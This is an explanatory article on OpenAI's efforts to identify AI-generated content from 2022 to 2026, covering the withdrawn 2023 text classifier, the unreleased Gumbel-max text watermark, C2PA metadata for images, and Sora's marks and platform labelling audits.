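# OpenAI's AI text classifier, text watermark and content provenance work, 2022 to 2026

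## The text classifier of 2023 and why it was withdrawn

Since 2022, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has tried several ways of letting people find out whether a text, image, video or audio recording came from an AI model. Information about where content came from and how it was made or changed is called provenance. The company's first public attempt after ChatGPT's release was the AI Text Classifier, a free web tool that it launched on 31 January 2023 and withdrew on 20 July of the same year.

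Much of the demand came from schools. ChatGPT had launched on 30 November 2022, and students soon found that it could answer take-home test questions. O'Brien and Gecker (2023) report in *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat* that New York City, Los Angeles and other large American school districts began to block ChatGPT, and that Sciences Po in Paris warned that students who used it secretly risked a ban. A technology specialist at a Maryland district expected districts like his to lift their blocks eventually, especially once OpenAI's detection service was in place. OpenAI also had other uses in mind, such as detecting automated disinformation campaigns and chatbots that pose as people.

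### Three ways to establish origin

A classifier is a model trained on examples, in this case many texts written by people and many written by AI. It scores a new text by which group the text resembles. It does not require cooperation from whoever produced the text, so in principle it can detect the output of any company's model. However, its answer is a guess based on style, and some people write in a style that resembles a model's.

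A watermark is a pattern that an AI company adds to content as its model generates it. In text, a secret key influences the model's choice of words in a way readers don't notice, and a program with the key can test for the pattern. The designer can calculate the error rate in advance. But a watermark covers only the models whose makers apply it, and rewriting the text can weaken it. OpenAI designed a text watermark in 2022 but did not release it.

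Signed metadata is a record attached to a file that lists the tool that made the file and the edits that followed. A cryptographic signature exposes any tampering with the record. OpenAI later adopted one such format, C2PA, for images. A valid record is strong evidence, but it is easily lost as the file is passed along, and text copied from a chat window has no file to attach a record to.

### From the GPT-2 detector to the AI Text Classifier

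OpenAI had released an earlier detector in 2019, alongside the largest version of GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT's models. The detector caught about 95% of the text that version produced. OpenAI considered this too low for a detector to be used alone, and recommended pairing it with metadata, human judgement and public education. It also expected detection to get harder as models grew larger.

The 2023 tool was meant to detect text from a wider range of models, made by OpenAI and others. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) says that the company gathered texts it believed people had written, including demonstration answers written for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor. It split each text into a prompt and a response, and had various language models write their own responses to the same prompt. OpenAI then fine-tuned a language model on the resulting pairs of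 human and AI text on the same topic. The pairing presumably kept the classifier from learning differences in subject matter instead of style.

A user pasted in at least 1,000 characters, roughly 150 to 250 words, and received one of five labels. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models* lists the score for each label and the share of human and AI texts that were given that label in OpenAI's test.

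| Label | Classifier score | Share of human texts | Share of AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely AI-generated | below 0.1 | 5% | 2% |
| Unlikely | 0.1 to 0.45 | 15% | 10% |
| Unclear | 0.45 to 0.9 | 50% | 34% |
| Possibly | 0.9 to 0.98 | 21% | 28% |
| Likely | above 0.98 | 9% | 26% |

Most coverage repeated the two numbers in the bottom row. The classifier correctly flagged 26% of AI texts (the detection rate) and wrongly flagged 9% of human texts (the false positive rate). OpenAI had already set the threshold for "likely" high to keep false positives down.

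Both figures come from what OpenAI called a "challenge set" of English texts, which was much harder than the company's validation set. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. According to The Decoder, the classifier's AUC was 0.97 on the validation set and 0.66 on the challenge set. OpenAI's previous classifier scored 0.95 and 0.43.

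OpenAI said openly that the classifier was very unreliable below 1,000 characters, significantly worse in languages other than English, and unreliable on code. No classifier can tell who wrote highly predictable text, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, because it is the same whether a person or an AI writes it. People could also edit AI text to evade detection, and the classifier was sometimes extremely confident in wrong answers about writing unlike its training data. The trade site CIO Dive reported that the tool was also likely to make errors on children's writing. OpenAI had not evaluated it on student essays, although teachers wanted to use it for them.

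The company therefore advised against using the classifier as a primary decision-making tool. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, told O'Brien and Gecker that the classifier "shouldn't be solely relied upon when making decisions." Leike also said that OpenAI did not know what patterns it picked up on, so a student accused because of its label would have had little to rebut.

### What a flag was worth

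Suppose a school collects 1,000 essays, and AI wrote 200 of them. With a detection rate of 26% and a false positive rate of 9%, the tool would flag 52 of the AI-written essays and 72 of the 800 that students wrote. Only 42% of the 124 flagged essays would be AI-written, so a teacher who treated every flag as proof would be wrong about the other 58%.

The general formula, with *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false positive rate and *p* for the share of essays that AI wrote, is

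share of flags that are correct = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The share of correct flags depends heavily on how many of the essays AI wrote. If AI wrote only 50 of the 1,000, about 13% of the flags are correct. If essays labelled "possibly" AI-generated also count as flagged, the tool flags 108 AI essays and 240 human ones in the original case, and the share of correct flags falls to 31%.

A clean result was even less informative to the teacher. AI wrote 148 of the 876 essays without a "likely" label, or 17%, compared with 20% of all the essays.

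### Outside tests

These calculations assume that the classifier performs the same on essays as on OpenAI's challenge set. Two groups of researchers tested it on material closer to what teachers see, and it did better on human writing than in OpenAI's tests.

For *Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses* (2023), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues took ten questions from each of 32 courses at New York University Abu Dhabi, with three student answers and three ChatGPT answers to each. They dropped questions with purely mathematical answers, leaving 280 questions. Counting both "possibly" and "likely" AI-generated as a flag, they found that OpenAI's classifier wrongly flagged 5% of the student answers and missed 49% of ChatGPT's. GPTZero, a rival tool, wrongly flagged 18% and missed 32%. At the OpenAI classifier's rates, the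 school in the example would get 102 correct flags and 40 false ones, so 72% of its flags would be right.

That advantage disappeared when the researchers ran ChatGPT's answers through a paraphrasing program, after which the classifier missed 98% of them. They counted an answer as missed if any one of several rewrites got past the classifier, so the figure is close to a worst case.

*Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 tools on 54 documents of known origin. Nine were human-written in English, nine were machine translations of human texts, 18 came straight from ChatGPT, and 18 were ChatGPT texts that a person had edited or a program had paraphrased. When only the firmest label counted as correct, OpenAI's classifier got 29 of the 54 documents right (54%) and tied with GPTZero for eighth place. OpenAI's 2019 detector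 came third with 39, although it had been trained to detect only GPT-2's output.

The classifier rated all 18 human documents, including translations, "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to be AI-generated. It firmly flagged only nine of the 18 unaltered ChatGPT texts and three of the 18 altered ones. Among the unaltered texts, it flagged two of nine in one batch and seven of nine in the other, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable. Still, both tests suggest that it missed a lot of AI-generated text and flagged human writing fairly rarely, at least at university level.

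Detectors can also wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers as AI-generated. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones, probably because the TOEFL essays used plainer vocabulary. The TOEFL essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity, which means a language model could predict their next words more easily. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the TOEFL essays' vocabulary, the false positive rate dropped to 12%.

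The paper lists one of the seven tools as "OpenAI", but the web address beside it belongs to the 2019 GPT-2 detector, so the study has no result for the 2023 classifier. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which means the 2019 tool was wrong about at least those 18, or about a fifth of the TOEFL essays tested. Whether the 2023 classifier shared the bias is unknown. It made no errors on nine machine-translated documents, but this is only weak evidence that it lacked the bias, because a translation program does not write like a language learner.

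### The withdrawal

OpenAI announced the withdrawal in a note at the top of the January post, which said that as of 20 July 2023 the classifier was "no longer available due to its low rate of accuracy." The company gave no new figures. It had known about the 26% detection rate and 9% false positive rate from the start, and had released the tool partly to learn whether something so imperfect was useful. The withdrawal suggests that it was not.

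News of the withdrawal spread as people noticed it. Goodwin reported in *OpenAI's AI Text Classifier no longer available* that the tool's address led to a "Page Not Found" message. Some of the press praised OpenAI's candour. In *OpenAI Quietly Removes AI Writing Detector*, Bret Kinsella, founder of the news site Voicebot, called the company's honesty "exactly what the market needs right now."

Universities had more at stake, because many already relied on similar products. Times Higher Education reported that Turnitin, which sells plagiarism software, had checked 65 million essays with its own AI detector in three months, and that 98% of its customers had adopted it. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at UNSW Sydney, argued that if the maker of the chatbots had given up, "there's probably no hope for outsiders like Turnitin." Academics warned that students under suspicion could do little to defend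 themselves, since an AI detector, unlike a plagiarism checker, finds no source text to compare.

Walsh's inference was hasty, because a classifier learns from a model's output, which outsiders can collect as easily as OpenAI can. Turnitin had also just come first in the test by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, classifying 41 of 54 documents correctly.

In the rest of the note, OpenAI said it was "currently researching more effective provenance techniques" for text, while for audio and visual content it had "made a commitment to develop and deploy mechanisms" that would show users what AI had generated.

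That commitment was among the voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI that the White House announced on 21 July, the day after the date in the note (Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023). The law firm Morrison Foerster reproduces the relevant item in *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*. It calls for "robust provenance, watermarking, or both" for audio and visual content, and OpenAI's note follows it almost word for word. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that the companies had apparently made no such promise for text.

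OpenAI withdrew its only current tool for text in the same week that it made a voluntary public pledge covering everything except text. The Star's *Tech titans promise watermarks to expose AI creations* (2023) quotes James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a ratings organisation, who welcomed the pledges but noted that many technology companies fail to honour voluntary ones.

### Classifiers since 2023

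OpenAI had still not released a new version of its text classifier when *AI for scientific integrity*, a 2025 review, discussed it. Other companies continued to develop their tools, which improved a great deal.

The best evidence comes from two economists at the University of Chicago. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: news articles, blogs, novels, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. They then had four AI models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each write a matching passage for every human one. On this material they tested three commercial detectors and one free baseline. These are the error rates when every tool flags a text at a score of 0.5 or more:

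| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| RoBERTa baseline | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

At these rates, if the school with 1,000 essays used GPTZero, the tool would flag about 194 of the 200 AI essays and six of the 800 human ones, even on the model it handled worst, so 97% of its flags would be correct. Pangram would flag about as many AI essays and, going by this sample, no human ones. Both are classifiers in the same broad sense as OpenAI's tool, so the failure of that one early product in 2023 is weak evidence of what the method can do.

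The baseline, a RoBERTa language model fine-tuned on GPT-2 output, has the same basic design as OpenAI's 2019 detector. Its result is hard to reconcile with the test by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, in which the 2019 detector did not flag any of the nine human-written English texts as AI-generated. The 95% is safer to treat as a reason to be wary of old free tools than as a measurement of OpenAI's.

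Jabarian and Imas also tested the detectors on AI texts rewritten by a "humanizer", a program designed to help AI text evade detection. GPTZero missed around half or more of these texts in most categories, while Pangram's accuracy largely held up. The sample contained no student essays and no separate group of non-native writers, and all four AI models date from mid-2025 or earlier. Jabarian and Imas do not expect their figures to last. They describe an arms race between detectors, models and humanizers, and call for regular public audits.

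Text with mixed authorship is even harder to classify. In *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (2025), researchers had AI models polish abstracts that people had written. GPTZero gave the abstracts an average AI probability of 20% after ChatGPT polished them and 56% after Gemini did. A school that allows the use of AI for grammar but forbids ghostwriting needs to distinguish grammar help from ghostwriting, and a single "AI-generated" score does not do that.

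## The text watermark OpenAI built and held back, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI already had a working prototype of a text watermark when it withdrew its classifier in July 2023. Its designer was Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas at Austin who took leave in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He described the project in a lecture in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's launch, and published the transcript as *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022).

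Aaronson started from the idea that most misuse of a text model depends on hiding the model's involvement, as when a student passes off a generated essay as their own or a propagandist makes a thousand generated comments look like the views of a thousand people. A hidden watermark would make both harder. He also considered having OpenAI store everything its models wrote and search the archive on request, but the results might reveal how other people had used the models.

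### How the Gumbel-max scheme works

A language model produces text one token at a time. It calculates a probability for each of about 100,000 possible next tokens, and OpenAI's server then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme keeps those probabilities and changes only how the server draws the token. He gave the exact rule in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023).

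A pseudorandom function takes a secret key, the few tokens that come before, and a candidate for the next token, and returns a number *r* between 0 and 1. These numbers look random to anyone without the key, but anyone who has it can calculate them again later. If *p* is the model's probability for a candidate, the server emits the candidate with the largest value of

*r*^(1/*p*).

Suppose the text so far is "The water was" and only two tokens are possible.

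| Token | Probability *p* | Keyed number *r* | *r*^(1/*p*) | Score if emitted, −ln(1 − *r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.7 |
| cold | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 2.3 |

The server picks "cold", although the model gave "warm" a higher probability. With another key or different preceding words, the *r* values would differ and the server might pick "warm". Averaged over all keys, it picks "warm" exactly 70% of the time.

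The reason is easier to see if the rule is treated as a race, as in *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper on a later watermark. Picking the largest *r*^(1/*p*) is the same as picking the smallest −ln(*r*)/*p*, which behaves like the waiting time for a bus that comes at random, on average *p* times a minute. If "warm" buses come 0.7 times a minute and "cold" buses 0.3 times, a "warm" bus arrives first 70% of the time.

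The watermark need not make the writing worse, which Aaronson said surprised people when he explained it. But it does reduce variety, because with a fixed key the same prompt always produces the same answer unless the server adds some true randomness, which weakens the watermark.

The detector needs only the text and the key, not the prompt or the model's probabilities. It recalculates *r* for every token and adds up the scores, −ln(1 − *r*). In text without the watermark, *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the score averages 1 per token. In watermarked text, the chosen tokens tend to have a high *r*, so the average is higher, about 1.45 at a step with the probabilities in the table.

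### Why long text is easier to detect

The average score rises more when the model has more freedom in choosing the next token, which is measured by entropy. If one token has all the probability, the server emits it regardless of its *r*, and the average stays at 1. With two equally likely tokens the average is 1.5, and with ten it is 2.9. A list of prime numbers therefore carries almost no watermark, and the 2023 classifier could not tell whether AI had written such a list either.

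Chance also matters less as the text gets longer. If every token is an even choice between two, watermarked text scores 30 on average after 20 tokens and unmarked text scores 20, but unmarked text still reaches 30 by chance about 2% of the time. After 200 tokens, the averages are 300 and 200. That gap is seven standard deviations, so unmarked text almost never reaches 300 by chance. If only one token in ten involved a choice, it would take 20,000 tokens to get a gap of seven standard deviations.

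Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed to detect the watermark grows with the inverse square of the average entropy, but only with the logarithm of the confidence required. He said in the lecture that a few hundred tokens seemed enough in practice for a reasonable signal. He was summarizing tests on a prototype built by Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, and gave no error rates.

The mark also survives light editing. In the version Aaronson described to AXRP, each *r* depended on a run of five tokens, so changing one token would spoil at most five scores. Ten scattered changes in a 300-token text would leave at least 250 scores intact.

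It was harder to decide who should be able to run the detector. If OpenAI published the key, anyone could check a text, but anyone could also keep editing a text until the watermark was gone, or add the watermark to something offensive and blame OpenAI. A web page where people paste in text would keep the key secret but still let evaders test their edits. Aaronson told Axios in *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) that this was why OpenAI had been wary of a public detector from the start.

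### The Wall Street Journal report

In the AXRP interview, published in April 2023, Aaronson said OpenAI was still weighing the pros and cons of using the watermark. It was still undecided on 4 August 2024, when the Wall Street Journal published Seetharaman and Barnum's "There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT. OpenAI Hasn't Released It". The article drew on internal documents and interviews with people familiar with the project. According to the passages quoted in Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024), staff had argued about the tool for roughly two years and it had been ready for about one, which would mean it was finished close to when OpenAI withdrew the classifier. One source said releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button."

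According to the internal documents, the watermark was 99.9% effective "when enough new text is created by ChatGPT." Many retellings omitted that condition. Justin Fisher, commenting on Daily Nous, objected that "enough" might mean many books' worth of text, and that the figure did not cover essays students had lightly edited.

Fisher was probably too pessimistic about length. For the text with even choices described above, 200 tokens are enough to detect 99.9% of watermarked texts with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Real prose can need more, but most student essays are several times that long. The point about editing is fair, because the quoted figure is for new text from ChatGPT. The figure also came without a false positive rate. If that rate was 0.1%, the school with 1,000 essays, 200 of them straight from ChatGPT, would get about 200 correct flags and one false flag.

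OpenAI commissioned two surveys in April 2023. In the first, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. The second surveyed ChatGPT users. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes its findings that 69% of them believed cheating detection technology would lead to false accusations, and that nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not.

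The second result is easy to overstate. It measures what people said they would do, using ChatGPT less doesn't necessarily mean leaving it, and the question assumed a rival without a watermark. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024) said only that a detector would put off nearly a third of users. If a rule required every company to use a watermark, there would be no such rival, and the survey result, as quoted, doesn't show how users would respond.

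The Decoder also summarises the Journal's reporting on the internal debate. Staff had discussed giving the detector to teachers, or to companies that help schools spot plagiarism. In early June 2024 they decided to look into less controversial alternatives. They also wanted a plan by the autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation, without which the company would risk its "credibility as responsible actors."

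This tool was very probably Aaronson's scheme or a descendant of it. The Decoder traced the tool to his work. The Journal reported that it slightly changes how ChatGPT selects tokens, which fits his scheme but would also fit other watermarks. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (2026), Aaronson writes that Kirchner implemented and tested the scheme and that OpenAI's leadership decided against deploying watermarking, and he refers readers to the Journal's report for more. Aaronson never published the paper he had planned, and OpenAI has not said whether the 2024 tool still used his rule or how it tested the tool.

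### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI responded the same day by updating *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), its May post announcing its image tools. OpenAI confirmed that it had developed a text watermark, which it called highly accurate, and said it was still considering the watermark while researching alternatives.

OpenAI's main technical objection was that bad actors could trivially get around the watermark by rewriting the whole text. Aaronson had conceded this in 2022. How much it matters depends on who the bad actor is. A state propaganda office will go to the trouble, but in Aaronson's experience as a professor, most students won't. He told Axios that most cheaters are "pretty low effort, otherwise they'd do the work." A Daily Nous commenter with 15 years of teaching experience, who signed as Ian, compared a watermark to a speed limit, which slows most drivers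 even though a determined one can ignore it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in 2026 that cheats already have ways around public classifiers and almost never use them.

Nate Sharadin, another Daily Nous commenter, thought that OpenAI's objection was decisive and that an evadable detector was useless. That standard would rule out classifiers too, since paraphrased text also evaded OpenAI's classifier. Sharadin's stronger point was that a company's watermark can identify only text from that company's models, so a negative result is weak evidence that a student didn't use AI. A positive result would still be good evidence that the student did, and a teacher who suspects cheating needs that more than a reliable negative result.

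The second reason was that a watermark could stigmatise AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers. OpenAI was worried about correct detections. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI can detect text generated by ChatGPT* (2024) explains the argument that less fluent people often use ChatGPT to help them reach native readers, and a detector would expose them. Classifiers have a different problem, which is that they can mistake a learner's own plain prose for a machine's. A watermark detector does not have this bias because it takes no account of style. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Hesitant to Release ChatGPT Detection Tool* (2024) conflated the two problems, writing that the tool might be biased "as we've seen with other AI detectors."

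The concern is real, because the watermark shows that ChatGPT produced the wording but not whose ideas the text contains. A school can address this by letting students use AI for language help. Non-native speakers who write without AI would also benefit if schools relied on a watermark instead of classifiers, which are most likely to falsely flag their writing. OpenAI's update doesn't mention this benefit. It says OpenAI's research suggested a disproportionate impact but gives no figures, so nobody outside the company can judge whether this benefit outweighs the harm.

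OpenAI also argued, correctly, that even a low false positive rate would produce many false positives if people applied the test to large volumes of text. If people had written all of the 65 million essays that Turnitin checked in 2023, a rate of one in a thousand would have meant 65,000 false accusations. But OpenAI can choose the rate. By Aaronson's rule, lowering it to one in a million only doubles the amount of text needed, and would reduce the false accusations to 65. The argument therefore supports not testing short messages, but does little to justify withholding the tool from teachers who mark long essays.

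The fourth reason was that OpenAI had put audio and visual content first because it was widely considered riskier. That matches the White House commitments of 2023, which left text out. It would explain a slow start on text, but not why OpenAI didn't use a tool that had been ready for a year.

### Signed metadata for text

Of the alternatives, OpenAI presented signed metadata most favourably. It said this method would produce no false positives, because nobody can forge the signature without the signing key. It added that this research was at an early stage.

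Copying and pasting text leaves any attached record behind, a problem the update does not mention. SiliconANGLE described the idea as metadata added to a document, which could work for a report that a user downloads from ChatGPT and forwards unchanged. If a user pasted a paragraph into an essay, OpenAI would need to find the record from the words alone. The obvious way is to keep an archive of everything ChatGPT has written, but that has the privacy problem that led Aaronson to look for another method.

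Metadata also does badly by the standard OpenAI applied to the watermark. Five months earlier, in a case study for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that had drawn up guidelines for AI-generated media, OpenAI (2024) wrote that even unsophisticated people could easily evade the metadata on images. Metadata would be even easier to remove from text, and people could remove it without meaning to. Signed metadata would produce almost no false accusations, but it would miss nearly all of the cases teachers care about.

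The August update referred readers to this case study for more on OpenAI's text research. The case study is mostly about images, and its only information on text watermarking is that OpenAI hired a researcher in 2022 to work on it. It also mentions a 2023 poll of 18,000 people in nine countries, which is probably the worldwide survey in the Journal's report.

Its account of the classifier helps explain the caution that followed. OpenAI released the tool partly because other detectors were circulating without clear statements of their limits, and withdrew it partly for fear that people were relying on it for serious decisions despite the warnings. OpenAI concluded that users may disregard a tool's limits and end up with false confidence. It therefore preferred to wait until the benefits of a provenance method were "significantly greater than the risk of over-confidence." It called how to recognise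 that point an open question, and said only that the method would at least have to be harder to evade.

This worry is reasonable after the experience of 2023, but the classifier was a poor precedent, because a watermark with error rates near 0.1% would deserve far more confidence. OpenAI was also less strict with images. By May 2024 it was adding metadata to every DALL·E 3 image, even though people could remove it, reasoning that a record that is hard to fake is still useful. That reasoning could apply at least as well to a text watermark that survives light editing.

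### The commercial explanation

The update did not mention the risk of losing users, which many readers took to be the real reason for holding the tool back. Daily Nous concluded that worries about profitability had apparently kept OpenAI from releasing it. The Decoder thought a working detector could threaten OpenAI's business if people value AI-written text less. Gizmodo was the bluntest, with a headline about a tool that might anger cheaters. An OpenAI spokesperson told Gizmodo that the watermark was "technically promising" but had important risks, including circumvention and the effect on non-English speakers. The spokesperson said the company was taking a "deliberate approach" because of the likely impact on "the broader ecosystem beyond OpenAI."

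The best evidence for the commercial explanation came later, from Aaronson. In an October 2025 talk, published as *Theory and AI Alignment*, he said that OpenAI had worried "among other things" that customers would hate watermarking and leave for a competitor. In his 2026 post, he wrote that this was the leadership's main worry. Aaronson wanted the company to use his invention, so he is not neutral. But he worked there during much of the debate, and his account is consistent with the survey OpenAI commissioned.

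Willison showed that the commercial and technical reasons are hard to separate. With several good chatbots on the market, a determined cheat can switch to one without a watermark, so a company that adds a watermark loses customers and catches few cheats. On this view, holding the watermark back made sense for OpenAI whichever reason mattered more, and the remedy has to cover the whole industry. Jason Kay, commenting on Daily Nous, wanted governments to require watermarks, and pointed out that printer makers have for decades added tiny yellow dots that identify which printer produced a page.

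Ian expected the other large companies to follow if OpenAI went first, because they would otherwise look irresponsible. But according to Mowshowitz, Google began rolling out a watermark for Gemini's text in 2024, before OpenAI had released one, and a test on 20 million responses found no difference in user feedback. The test is good evidence that users do not notice a loss of quality, but it does not measure how many would leave after learning about the watermark, which OpenAI had asked about in its survey. OpenAI did not announce a watermark for ChatGPT's text until October 2026, and *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives the reason as compliance with the EU's AI Act.

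## Marking images, video and audio, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI moved faster on images than on text. On 6 February 2024, about half a year after its White House pledge, it announced that images from DALL·E 3, its image generator at the time, carried C2PA metadata. Silicon Republic (2024) reported that the change covered ChatGPT and the API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products, and that it would reach phone users by 12 February.

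C2PA is short for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that maintains the format. Six organisations, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing it in 2021. Camera makers and news organisations use it too, often under the name Content Credentials.

### How C2PA metadata works

A C2PA record is stored in the file with the image data. According to Adobe's *C2PA metadata*, the record can show who signed it and when, which app or device made the file, how the file was later edited, and which AI tool was involved. OpenAI published the record of a DALL·E picture of a cat as an example. It lists DALL·E and a conversion to another file format, and gives the picture's date as 5 May 2024.

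The software calculates a hash of the image, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. It writes the hash into the record and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm who signed the record and that no one has changed it since, and recalculate the hash to confirm that the image is still the same.

Software that supports C2PA adds a signed entry to the record for each edit. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks ChatGPT to put a Santa hat on a DALL·E caterpillar, and the updated record shows the original picture, the edit and the tool used. Software without C2PA support may drop the record, or leave one that no longer matches the image.

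A missing record does not show whether a file was made with AI. Most existing photographs have no record, and neither do images from AI tools that don't use the format. A screenshot creates a new file without the original's record. OpenAI warned in its February announcement that metadata was not a "silver bullet", and that most social media platforms removed it from uploaded images.

### The DALL·E 3 classifier

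In May 2024 OpenAI joined C2PA's steering committee and launched a $2 million fund for AI education with Microsoft. The fund supports groups such as Older Adults Technology Services, part of the American seniors' organisation AARP.

The same announcement introduced a classifier for images. In internal tests it correctly identified about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images made without AI. Compression, cropping and changes in colour saturation made little difference, but some other alterations reduced its accuracy. Its results were far better than those of the 2023 text classifier, but it had the narrower task of recognising DALL·E 3 images, and it flagged only 5% to 10% of images from other AI models.

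Suppose a newsroom checks 10,000 images, of which 100 come from DALL·E 3, 500 come from other AI models and the rest are photographs. The classifier would flag 98 of the DALL·E 3 images, 25 to 50 of the other AI images and up to 47 photographs. If it flagged 47 photographs, only 50% to 58% of the flagged images would be from DALL·E 3. It would also miss at least 450 of the images from other AI models, so the absence of a flag would not show that an image was real.

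At launch, OpenAI let research labs and research-oriented journalism nonprofits apply to test the classifier, but did not open it to the public. Two years later, OpenAI said its new public verification page built on lessons from that preview, but gave no results from the testers. The new page looks for metadata and watermarks instead of guessing from an image's appearance. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models it has retired or plans to retire, gives 12 May 2026 as the date DALL·E 3, the classifier's original target, left the API. The verification page opened a week later.

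### Sora's visible and invisible marks

OpenAI previewed Sora, its video generator, in February 2024 and released it ten months later, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its powerful AI video app* (2026). Its videos carried C2PA metadata and a visible watermark. Sora 2 followed in September 2025, with an app that let people insert themselves into short videos. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI promised a visible watermark on all videos "at launch", C2PA metadata on every video, and internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora.

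OpenAI applied these measures less widely than it had promised. The Sora 2 system card, OpenAI's safety document for the model, described them as applying only to the company's own products, with a moving visible mark on downloads from its website and app. In October 2025, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that the version for developers added neither the visible mark nor the metadata, and that Pro subscribers could download some videos without the visible mark. By March 2026, OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) promised the visible mark only on "many outputs".

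It is less clear how reliably the app itself added metadata. The Post found a complete record in the one Sora clip it tested. A user found no C2PA data in Sora 2 downloads that had the visible mark, and concluded in *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* that OpenAI's claim was false. The Post and the user may have obtained their files in different ways. Still, OpenAI's phrase "all Sora videos" was an overstatement, if only because of the developer version.

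Within weeks of Sora 2's launch, websites were offering to remove the visible mark from its videos. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted a fake video of a fire, without the mark, on Instagram, LinkedIn and YouTube, and none of them labelled it as AI-generated.

Chatbots sometimes failed to recognise Sora videos as AI-generated even when the mark was intact. The Decoder describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which Grok missed 30% of the marked videos and ChatGPT, OpenAI's own chatbot, missed 7.5%. Only Gemini recognised them all. Grok identified one clip as footage from "Sora News", a broadcaster that does not exist.

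OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026, the day after its updated safety post. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) noted that Sora used a lot of computing power at a time when every leading AI company was short of it. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* confirms that the website and app closed on 26 April. OpenAI scheduled the API to shut down on 24 September and did not name a replacement. Copies of Sora videos can remain in circulation after the shutdown, and many of them no longer carry any mark.

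### What social platforms do with the metadata

C2PA metadata can inform viewers only if the platform where they see an image or video reads the metadata and displays it. Reporters at the Post uploaded their Sora clip to eight social platforms with the default settings, then checked whether each platform kept the metadata or told users that the video was synthetic. The clip's metadata included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI".

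All eight platforms removed the metadata from the clip. Only YouTube added a disclosure, a note in the video's description that called the clip "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the platforms, sit on C2PA's steering committee alongside OpenAI. A single clip can't show how often each platform fails to keep the metadata, but the result suggests that losing it was normal.

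Indicator ran larger tests of how often platforms label AI content. In the first, published in October 2025, it posted 516 AI images and videos across Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third.

For the second audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, Indicator made more than 200 new images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms in early 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images.

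OpenAI's files did much better than these averages. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), a summary by the news metadata standards body IPTC, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every OpenAI image and video in the audit. LinkedIn missed Meta's files, which carried a different kind of metadata, and Pinterest could read OpenAI's simple C2PA records but not Google's more complex ones. Instagram apparently did not check C2PA records.

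This was an improvement in five months for OpenAI's files, at least on those three platforms. But a platform can read a record on upload, display a label and then delete the record, so a label on LinkedIn doesn't help someone who receives a copy of the image elsewhere. People also have to notice the label. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that labels "only help where people encounter content", and viewers of the Post's clip on YouTube had to open the description to find one.

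### Adding a watermark and a public check

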